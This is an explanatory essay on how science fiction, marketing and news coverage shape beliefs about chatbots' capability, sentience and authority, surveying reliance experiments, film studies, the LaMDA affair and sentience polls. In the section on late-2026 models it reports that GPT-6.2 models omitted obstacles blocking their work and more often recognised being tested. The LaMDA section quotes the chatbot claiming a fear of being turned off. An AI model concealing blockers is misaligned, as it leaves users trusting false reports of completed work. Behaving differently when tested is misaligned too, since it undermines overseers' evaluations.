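# How science fiction, marketing and press coverage shape what people believe about chatbots

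## What people believe about chatbots, and how a story could change it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, usually in text. Programmers have written them since the 1960s, when ELIZA used a handful of simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. Today's widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. According to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), about 10% of the world's adults use ChatGPT at least weekly, and roughly one query in four is a search for information.

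Few of those users know much about how an LLM works. Their picture of it comes partly from using it and partly from advertisements, news reports about the latest model, and films in which a ship's computer turns on the crew. Researchers in psychology and communication have tried to find out how much these media sources matter. This is difficult because "what people believe about chatbots" covers several beliefs that can change independently.

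### Capability, sentience and authority

A capability belief is what a person thinks a chatbot can do, such as write a working program or search the web. A belief about sentience concerns whether the chatbot can feel or have experiences. Sentience is separate from intelligence. Hardly anyone thinks a chess program enjoys winning, even though it beats every grandmaster, and a newborn baby plainly feels pain though it can do almost nothing. People give a chatbot authority when they treat its answers as if they came from an expert or a reference work.

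Suppose a tenant whose landlord is withholding her deposit asks a chatbot how many days the law gives him to return it, and copies the number into an angry letter without checking it. She then spends the evening sorting two years of bank statements into a rent record by hand, because she thinks chatbots can only write sentences. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as able to create and host a web app from a typed request, so a chatbot could have built her a rent tracker. She overestimates the chatbot's authority and underestimates its capability. A newspaper column warning that chatbots are less clever than they look might lead her to check the number, but it would also make her more likely to sort the statements by hand.

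In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) draws a related distinction between task competence (what a system can reliably do) and agency (beliefs, desires and aims of its own). Lin thinks some people credit a model with a mind because its performance impresses them, while others dismiss the performance because they are sure it has no mind. Lin recommends asking which concrete tasks the system performs reliably and, separately, what kind of agency one is attributing to it. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not estimate how many people make either mistake.

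### How good chatbots are in late 2026

Calling a belief about chatbots "too high" or "too low" requires a measure of what they can do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments and scores how well it works out what to do. These are best-case figures, because the company publishes the highest score at any effort setting, and the ChatGPT most people open may differ slightly (Fortune, 2026). The successor models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in November and fail in more ordinary ways. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in two tests they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, although extra instructions in its coding tool Codex cut these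 omissions substantially. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the release, covers the problem under its own heading, "Blocker Deception". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers ran into unproductive loops, tasks that stopped before they were finished and confusing replies, and that OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), relays the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any test score a slightly less certain guide to everyday behaviour.

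The omitted obstacle matters most for beliefs about a chatbot's authority. A user who cannot check the work herself depends on the chatbot's report of it, and that report is least reliable when something went wrong. She could be right that the chatbot can do her bookkeeping and still be wrong to take "done" as proof that it did.

The standard for judging these beliefs also changes quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. Yazan and colleagues had to deal with this kind of change while preparing their experiment. They had planned to take all their questions from a public collection of exchanges in which users had judged both chatbots' answers bad, but current LLMs could answer most of them correctly, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves. Somebody who said in 2023 that a chatbot could not be relied on for hard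 mathematics was right, but would now be dismissing something the systems demonstrably do. Poll results also go out of date, since an answer that counted as a mistake when the pollster asked the question may have become true since.

Scientists have no comparable, agreed test for sentience in an LLM, so overestimating it means being more confident than the evidence supports. Lin's warning that fluent style is not evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing applies here, because an LLM writes fluently whether or not it has them.

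### Measuring beliefs, and measuring what people do

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to measure these beliefs. A polling firm asks a large sample the same question and reports the share who chose each answer. This makes polls good for studying beliefs about what chatbots can do and for comparing countries or years. They work less well when people have no settled view, because a respondent who has never wondered whether ChatGPT has feelings will still choose an answer.

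Psychologists more often ask participants to rate the extent to which a system has each of several mental capacities, such as remembering, intending or feeling tired. The resulting mental-capacity attribution score can pick up a small shift that a yes-or-no question would miss, but the ratings can be hard to interpret. Many chatbots store notes about their users, so a high rating for "can remember" might reflect either a fair view of the product or a belief that it has something like a human memory.

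Researchers can also watch what people do when a chatbot's advice may be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, distinguish trust, a subjective belief, from reliance, which can be observed. In their experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, chose again, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Yazan and colleagues used a looser set-up, closer to ordinary searching. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could look anything up elsewhere, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

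Such experiments yield two error rates. Overreliance is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the user accepts. Underreliance is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90, both rates still depend on which ten she rejected.

| The ten answers she rejects | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Right answers rejected | Underreliance |
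|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten wrong | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Two wrong, eight right | 18 of 20 | 90% | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| All ten right | 20 of 20 | 100% | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |

The middle row is what she would get on average if she rejected answers at random. Even in the top row, where she never rejects a right answer, she accepts half of the errors, because she accepts ten more answers than there are right ones.

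Reliance rates are hard to compare across studies that count different problems. Srinivasan and Thomason count only those on which the user's own first answer differed from the AI's, since agreeing with a machine that agrees with you reveals little about reliance. Suppose the user in the middle row had first answered alone and disagreed with the chatbot on 30 questions, 20 where it was right and 10 where it was wrong. She stuck to her own answer on the same ten as before. By this count, her overreliance is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and her underreliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%, which is four times the earlier figure even though her behaviour is the same.

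Using their own version of the rates, Srinivasan and Thomason found that medical doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. So doctors who trust the AI more seem to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones. The groups were small, with 20 doctors per condition, and the assistant was a simulation that the researchers set to be right about 71% of the time. Yazan and colleagues likewise fixed their chatbot's accuracy at half and picked questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. Figures like these describe how people respond to errors when errors are common. They don't measure how often people go wrong with a real chatbot in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

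### Four routes from a message to a belief

Researchers repeatedly describe four ways a film or a headline might change these beliefs, and the four work on very different timescales.

Cultivation theory, which communication researchers developed in the 1970s, describes how years of television gradually shape viewers' picture of the real world. Later researchers applied it to single genres such as science fiction. On this account, no one film matters much, but a person who has watched many films about scheming or lovesick computers may come to expect any machine that uses language fluently to have an inner life.

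Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Absorbed viewers argue back less, so they may not question the story's assumptions. Studies have found little sign that labeling a story "fact" or "fiction" changes how absorbed people become, so knowing that a film is made up may protect viewers less than they think.

Framing means presenting a subject so that one aspect of it stands out. A journalist covering the November launch that Keverenge described could lead with the impressive benchmark scores or with the testers stuck in loops. Both versions would be accurate, but their readers would form different impressions of the chatbot.

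Priming happens before an experience and affects how a person interprets it. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that, at the model's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested it might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Someone who reads that before opening the app may see a good answer as a glimpse of general intelligence, while someone who has just read an article on "glorified autocomplete" may see the same answer as a trick.

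These mechanisms overlap. A framed article is also a prime if someone reads it just before trying a chatbot, and a transporting film adds to the repeated exposure behind cultivation. Still, their effects should differ. A belief formed by cultivation should be stronger in people with longer exposure and hard to change. A belief formed by a prime might fade by the next morning, or after a few conversations in which the chatbot fails to live up to it.

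### Correlation, cause and the coin toss

A survey might find that keen viewers of science fiction are more likely than others to think chatbots have feelings. The films may have given them the idea. It is just as possible that people who already find thinking machines plausible enjoy films about them. Age might also explain both, if younger people watch more science fiction and spend more time talking to chatbots. Analysts can adjust for age, education and anything else the survey covered, but not for factors it left out.

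Random assignment deals with this by taking the choice away from the participants. The researcher uses a coin toss or a computer to decide who reads the glowing article and who reads the sober one. Science-fiction fans, sceptics and engineers then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and traits that nobody measured are roughly balanced too. If the groups afterwards differ by more than chance would produce, the article caused the difference.

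The experiment by Yazan and colleagues contains both experimental and correlational evidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a warm chatbot, whose answers opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, or to a neutral one that gave the same content. Participants agreed more often with the warm version's wrong answers, and because of the random assignment, the researchers could attribute this to the style. They also found a link between people's general trust in chatbots and their decisions to check an answer. But the researchers did not assign trust, and participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, when they had just spent about twenty minutes on the study, so checking may have affected trust rather than the reverse. The comparison of trusting and wary doctors has a milder form of this problem. Each trust rating came before the decision it was compared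 with, but the more trusting doctors may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Random assignment gives more certainty about cause, but it tends to limit studies to small, brief exposures. An experimenter can show people an article or a ten-minute clip and measure their beliefs straight afterwards, but cannot keep half a population away from science fiction for twenty years. Experiments therefore suit framing and priming well, while the evidence for cultivation comes largely from surveys, which make it hard to tell whether media exposure shaped people's beliefs or the reverse.

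## Science fiction films and the picture of AI that viewers carry away

Few Americans think of a film first when they think of artificial intelligence. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Only 8% gave an answer in the category of robots and science fiction, such as *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

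Robots came up far more often before ChatGPT. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 US adults, surveyed through the research organisation NORC, for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Robots were mentioned by 29%, and science fiction by 11%, often a film with a menacing machine. That spring, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 people to describe AI in one word for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, and 37% chose "robot" or a similar word. The fall to 8% in Pew's survey is probably less steep than it looks, because Pew asked for a technology, which encourages people to name products, and each team used its own rules to categorise the answers.

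However, the first thing people associate with AI is a weak guide to what they believe about it. A person can answer "ChatGPT" in a poll and still half expect it to have plans of its own, because the machines in films do. Films may also influence people more if they have no experience with chatbots. In the Pew survey, 51% of adults did not use chatbots, though 87% had heard at least a little about them.

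### What people can imagine and what they expect

Most surveys ask only what people think of AI, which makes it hard to tell what they fear from what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated the two in *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. Thirty interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and thirty with other students between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, whether or not it seemed likely. They asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

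Students easily came up with bad futures, many of them from films. They described wars between people and robots, dictatorships run by machines, and humans with nothing left to do, as in *WALL-E*. About a third of the students gave a title instead of a description, such as "Like the Matrix!", assuming the interviewer would know the plot.

The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They hoped for better healthcare, or for machines that would do the washing-up and run the house by voice command, and much of what they described resembled the present with more appliances. Hardly anyone could name a film that showed a good future with AI. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some found the good future easier, and one of them explained that he wanted it to happen, which Vicsek and Pinter treat as a sign of wishful thinking.

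Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Others had picked up the plots from friends or from jokes on the internet. This makes cultivation, the slow shaping of beliefs by years of viewing, harder to measure, because a researcher who compares keen viewers with non-viewers will find little difference if the non-viewers have absorbed the same stories second-hand.

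When asked about their expectations, the students were generally sceptical of the films. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two thought it highly realistic, but the usual view was that the films contained some truth and exaggerated it enormously. Many placed the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years in the future. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real problem with AI because it sounds like the plot of a film. If they are right, science fiction could lead people to underestimate AI's problems as well as to fear AI, but the interviews don't show how common this is.

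The later students had used ChatGPT and similar tools, and they drew less on films and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. The earlier students had often assumed that a machine could not make real art, but that assumption had largely disappeared by 2024–25. Some of the later students thought the films looked less far-fetched now that chatbots already talked so fluently, while others felt that using a chatbot had shown them how much the films exaggerate.

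These interviews are good evidence that students refer to films when they talk about AI, but weaker evidence that films caused the imbalance between the bad and good futures they described. Asking someone to imagine a terrible future with robots is likely to prompt a film reference. Stories also need conflict, as one of the students pointed out, so a catastrophe may be easier to describe vividly than a happy future in any culture. Testing this would require people who had never encountered these stories, and few such people live in Budapest. The differences between the two groups may also partly reflect which students happened to take part.

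### What regular viewers think of AI

Frequent viewers of science fiction were more favourable to AI than people who did not watch it, according to a NORC survey designed by University of Delaware researchers. The university announced in August 2020 that 67% of frequent viewers thought we should do more to develop AI, against 55% of non-viewers. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would benefit society. This is the opposite of what we would expect if menacing films made people hostile to AI. However, people who already like the idea of thinking machines may choose films about them, which could account for some or all of the 12-point gap.

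Brewer and colleagues later analysed the same survey with statistical controls for education, income, sex, political party, religious attendance, deference to scientists and several other traits. They used three questions to measure support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Each step up in viewing, from "less often" through "a few times a month" and "a few times a week" to "nearly every day", was associated with 0.04 points more support. Daily viewers would score about 0.12 points above people who rarely watched, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect who the viewers are. The comparison is not exact, because the 67% and 55% come from a single question. The analysis also held constant how closely people followed technology news, so if films had led some viewers to take an interest in that news, the estimate would leave out that part of the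 films' influence.

The researchers surveyed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Repeating the survey helps with self-selection because the researchers can measure how each person's attitude changed from its earlier level. Viewing did not predict any overall change in attitude. The model's predictions for the second survey suggest that viewing mattered only in combination with other habits.

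| Group | Rarely watch science fiction | Watch it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follow technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talk about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

*Predicted support for AI, from 0 to 4.*

Science fiction fans who followed the news were the warmest towards AI, and fans who talked about technology with friends and family were the coldest. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage in 2020, which was mostly favourable, may have made fiction's friendly robots seem plausible and its killer robots seem silly, whereas conversation may favour killer robots because they make better stories. This is a guess, because nobody measured the content of the conversations. Combining fandom with following the news or talking about technology also explained less than one additional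 percentage point of the differences between people's attitudes, and the table shows the extremes.

The link was stronger for a technology that does not exist. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 US adults in February 2024 about mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind onto a computer. On a 0-to-4 scale of support, each step up in science fiction viewing went with about 0.31 points more support, or roughly 0.9 points between the lightest and heaviest viewers. Viewing had no significant overall link with the belief that anyone would develop the technology. Viewers who felt more immersed in science fiction thought mind uploading somewhat more likely, by 0.09 points per step on a 0-to-3 scale. Similarly, films helped the Budapest students picture a future without persuading them that it was coming.

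People seem unlikely to pick their films because of a prior opinion about mind uploading, as Brewer and Cuddy acknowledge. But a general taste for outlandish technology could still explain both why people watch these films and why they support mind uploading. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed people only once, so they could not check whether anyone's view had changed.

Nader and colleagues asked more directly what AI can do. Only 87 of their 1,222 respondents (7%) ticked "feel emotion" and 228 (19%) "take over the world", while 624 (51%) ticked "replace human jobs". Respondents who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. Their answers differed more according to whether they thought entertainment media depict AI realistically.

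| Belief | Entertainment depicts AI realistically | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

*Percentages worked out from the counts in Nader and colleagues' study. The first two rows leave out people who took neither side.*

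Nader and colleagues describe people who find portrayals of AI realistic as nearly four times as likely to see themselves in a relationship with an AI. That figure is a ratio of odds (the number who say yes divided by the number who say no), and the share who say yes is a little under three times as large, still a big difference. The gap on whether AI will take over the world is much smaller. With 455 people in one group and 175 in the other, it could easily be chance, although the study reports it as significant.

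More than half of the respondents said that *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, was realistic. Reverse causation is more plausible here than anywhere else, because people who already think such a romance possible will naturally find the film realistic, even if it taught them nothing.

### Experiments with films and film references

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. None of the students had seen either film. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and his household robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The two groups found their films about equally absorbing, with average scores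 of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, so any later difference is unlikely to come from one film being more gripping.

Viewers of the robot film felt they had a much clearer idea of what a care robot for the elderly might be, scoring a full point higher than the control group on a 1-to-5 scale. About 16 days later, the gap was still 0.97 points. This persistence is notable because most of the supposed effects of media on beliefs about AI come with no follow-up measurement.

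Willingness to use such a robot hardly differed between the groups. The robot group scored 0.16 points higher straight after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and neither difference was significant. With so few participants, the first result is consistent with anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds. Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect of 0.30 points, in which the film made the idea clearer, people with a clearer idea felt that care robots fitted their principles better, and people who felt this fit were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first step, because the researchers did not randomly assign how clear the idea was to people or what principles they held. If the chain did add 0.30 points, something else must have lowered willingness to leave a total of 0.16. The researchers suggest that a clearer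 picture of a robot may also put some people off.

A clear picture of a robot can also be inaccurate. Participants were asked whether they could name several chores that a robot might do for an old person, just after spending an hour and a half watching one do them. They left with a definite picture of a machine that a screenwriter had invented. This may be the most important result in the film literature for beliefs about capability, since people with a definite picture may feel less need to find out what the real product does.

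The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction films influence opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban often call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons complain that the phrase is persuasive because it evokes *The Terminator*. In an article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter explain that they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase. Before asking about the weapons, they asked half of the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen. They asked the other half afterwards, so that only the first half had been reminded of films when they gave their opinion.

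Neither change made a significant difference across the sample. People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons than others, and the most devoted fans were more opposed still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure for it in the article. Because the order of the questions was random, the extra opposition among fans can be attributed to being reminded of the films. Fans' greater opposition in general can't be attributed to the films in the same way, because they had chosen to watch them.

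Heavy viewers of science fiction were more favourable to developing AI in one survey and more hostile to robot weapons in another. Both results are easier to explain if fans have stronger or more detailed opinions about particular machines and apply them to whatever the pollster mentions. A general liking or dislike of AI picked up from films would not explain both.

Film images can also influence opinion in combination with text. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, published in 2021 by members of the same team, that paired texts about AI with images. Support for AI was highest among people who read about it as social progress and saw harmless helper robots. It was lowest among people who read warnings and saw menacing figures such as Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Because participants saw still images only for a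 moment, the experiment is better evidence about priming and framing than about the effects of a whole film.

### Does fiction mislead people who know it is fiction?

Some critics think these stories directly distort public judgement. Ed Finn, writing in the *New York Times*, called the killer-robot story "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence decisions about how such systems should operate. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also complained that popular culture distracts the public from what the technology can currently do, though they were giving an opinion about the public, not measuring it.

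The opposing view is that audiences know they are watching a film. Vicsek and Pinter cite the British researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who found in 2010 that most people she studied did not treat films about biotechnology as straightforward predictions. Young and Carpenter reach a similar conclusion about weapons. When they asked people why they opposed them, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. On this view, critics who blame Hollywood for public fears risk dismissing objections that have nothing to do with Hollywood.

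Much of the disagreement is about what "mislead" means. If it means persuading people that the plot will come true, the evidence is mostly against the critics. Only two of the 60 Budapest students found science fiction highly realistic, and the 2020 panel detected no general shift among viewers. But people are poor judges of what influences them, as shown by the seven students who denied any influence and then cited a film. People also pick up smaller beliefs from stories. Appel and colleagues summarise experiments in which readers used incorrect facts from a story to answer general-knowledge questions shortly afterwards. Fantastic settings weakened this effect but did not remove it. A viewer could therefore reject the robot uprising and still come to assume, for example, that a machine that talks fluently must want something.

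*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that the effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context. That seems to describe the findings accurately, but such a general claim is hard to refute. Vicsek and Pinter's more specific view is easier to test. They think fiction limits which futures people can describe in detail but affects their forecasts only weakly and indirectly. It would count against their view if people who had watched several hopeful films about AI could describe a good future no better than people who had not.

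No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people a film or a story and then measured their beliefs about chatbots. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), whose participants read non-fiction articles. The film studies mostly concern robots, weapons or AI in general rather than chatbots, and none measures whether people would believe a chatbot's answer. That omission matters because films tend to show machines as treacherous but seldom wrong about facts, so a viewer could come away too suspicious of a chatbot's motives and too trusting of its answers.

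Appel and colleagues' design would suit this question well. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *Her* or a romance that doesn't involve computers, then ask whether a chatbot can feel, which tasks it can do, and whether they would check what it told them about a medicine. They would need to repeat the questions a few weeks later, since an effect that had vanished by then would look like priming. They would also need enough people who had never used a chatbot to compare them with regular users. If the later Budapest interviews are a guide, the film should change the non-users' answers more.

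## The LaMDA affair and the belief that chatbots are sentient

In June 2022, less than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that one of the company's chatbots was a person. Lemoine had spent seven years at Google and worked in its Responsible AI organisation. The chatbot ran on an LLM called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Google had not released LaMDA and hardly anyone outside the company could try it, so the public learned about it almost entirely from the press and from Lemoine's transcript of conversations with it.

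### What Lemoine claimed

Lemoine began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to check whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language, according to the *Post* article that broke the story, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). Conversations about religion led to others about LaMDA's rights. One concerned the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect itself unless that would harm a person or break an order. Lemoine thought the law made robots into slaves. LaMDA replied with a question about whether a butler is a slave, and when Lemoine pointed out that butlers are paid, it replied that an AI doesn't need money. Lemoine took this as a sign that LaMDA was aware of its own needs.

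Lemoine's *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a memo he shared with Google executives in April 2022, contains a long interview with the chatbot. He and an unnamed collaborator assembled it from nine conversations over two days in March. They shortened and reordered the exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, but by their account they left LaMDA's wording unchanged. LaMDA's replies describe it as a person who feels joy and loneliness, meditates every day and has "a very deep fear of being turned off".

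Lemoine and his collaborator invited these answers. Near the start of the conversation, Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. The collaborator later compared it to Johnny 5, the robot in the film *Short Circuit* that comes alive after a lightning strike and struggles to convince people of it. An LLM produces a likely continuation of the text so far, and in a conversation like this one, the likely next line is what a sentient machine in a film would say. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2024) explains that Google had also tuned LaMDA using crowd workers' ratings of how sensible, specific and interesting its replies were. This tuning probably favoured vivid answers over flat ones.

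Some of LaMDA's replies can't have been true. It said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, and Lemoine himself remarked that it had told him about being in a classroom.

Tiku also tried the chatbot and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. This is a reasonable account of how LLMs behave, but it undermines his evidence that LaMDA was sentient. If LaMDA's answers followed the expectations of whoever was typing, its "yes" to Lemoine was no better as evidence than its "no" to Tiku.

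The memo is more cautious than Lemoine's reputation suggests. He wrote that nobody could yet settle whether LaMDA was sentient. He also wrote that it generated many personas, whose properties could change between conversations, and he was unsure whether to ask about the sentience of each persona or of the whole system. He was blunter in public, telling Tiku, "I know a person when I talk to it." He said he had reached that conclusion as a priest (he is an ordained Christian mystic) and only then tried to prove it by experiment. Shardlow and Przybyła quote a tweet in which he wrote that no scientific framework existed for deciding the matter and that his opinions rested on his religious beliefs.

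### How Google and researchers replied

Two Google executives, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into Lemoine's claims and rejected them. On 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. By then he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and had spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The company dismissed him in July. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, it called his claims "wholly unfounded", said that LaMDA had gone through 11 reviews, and attributed his dismissal to repeated violations of employment and data security policies.

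Google's position was less consistent than the statement implies. Two days before Tiku's article, Agüera y Arcas had written in *The Economist* that neural networks were moving towards consciousness, and that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet when talking to LaMDA.

Outside researchers mostly explained why the transcript was so convincing. In an interview for Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Lemoine's impression to seeing a face in the moon. The linguist Emily Bender told Tiku that machines can now generate words mindlessly, but "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, argued that the controversy distracted from the harm AI systems already do to people.

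Lemoine's transcript gave no good reason to believe that LaMDA was sentient, but that doesn't prove it felt nothing. Shardlow and Przybyła argue that it could not be conscious, using Integrated Information Theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole. But scientists disagree about that theory and its rivals. The Google DeepMind researcher Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, reports that most experts doubt current AI is conscious but considers the question unanswerable for now, because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. A Google spokesman who told the *Post* that there was "lots of evidence against" LaMDA's sentience was therefore claiming more than anyone could demonstrate.

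A chatbot's denial that it is conscious is equally weak evidence. In March 2026 Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, and it said it was not. Developers usually train chatbots to answer such questions in a safe, neutral way, so the reply mostly reflects that training.

### How the press framed the story

Early headlines named Lemoine's employer alongside his claim. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) is typical. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) led with the suspension, which makes the story sound more like one about a whistleblower. Both headlines were accurate, but "Google engineer" suggests that he had discovered something in the system's inner workings. He had been reading the chatbot's replies like anyone else, and he gave religious reasons for his view.

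Critics blamed the *Post* for this. One Stanford expert quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Is Google's AI sentient?* called the coverage "pure clickbait" that depended on having a Google engineer to put in the headline. In *Google AI Fracas Shows How The Modern Ad-Based Press Tends To Devalue The Truth*, Techdirt guessed that Marcus's rebuttal reached a tiny fraction of the original story's audience, but gave no figures. Tiku's article included Google's denial, Bender's objection and the flat answer LaMDA gave Tiku, so people who read to the end got a much more sceptical story than those who saw only the headline.

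The wording of the coverage also mattered. An early version of *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) lists phrases from the *Post* article that treat LaMDA as human, such as "the AI was able to change Lemoine's mind".

Other writers framed the claim as foolish, most bluntly in The Daily Beast's *Stop Saying That Google's AI Is Sentient, You Dupes*. A sceptical blog post, also called *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), opens by comparing the affair to the plot of "a feel-good science fiction movie", in which the engineer would rescue the program from its corporate owners. A reader in June 2022 could have seen the idea of a sentient chatbot presented as a discovery, a joke or a film plot. Nobody appears to have measured what readers believed before and after the story.

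### How many people think AI is sentient

The longest-running survey on the question comes from the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that in late 2021, 18% of US adults thought some existing AI was sentient, compared with 17% in November 2026. Each of the five surveys used a new, nationally representative sample of between 1,099 and 1,344 people. With samples that size, the one-point fall is consistent with a true change anywhere from a fall of about four points to a rise of about two.

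Other researchers have found much larger numbers. In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, in a study published in 2024. Two-thirds gave a rating above 1, attributing at least some degree of experience to it. When Colombatto and Fleming used the same scale a year later with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, 57% gave a rating above 1. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports those figures.

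*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed. The median answer was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public. For 2034, the medians were 25% and 30%. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes another survey, of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

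| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2026 | Whether any existing AI is sentient | 17% yes |
| Colombatto and colleagues, 2024 | To rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100 | 57% above 1, median 6 |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | The chance that some AI has subjective experience now | Median 5% (public), 1% (researchers) |
| Seventy-country survey described by Shevlin | Whether they had ever believed their chatbot was conscious | About a third yes |

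These results are compatible. A woman who thinks ChatGPT almost certainly feels nothing might rate it 6 out of 100, which would place her among the 57%. She might say 5% if asked for a probability, and she would probably say no or "not sure" if asked whether any existing AI is sentient. She might also remember a chatbot's reply so apt that for a moment she believed someone was there, which would put her in Shevlin's third.

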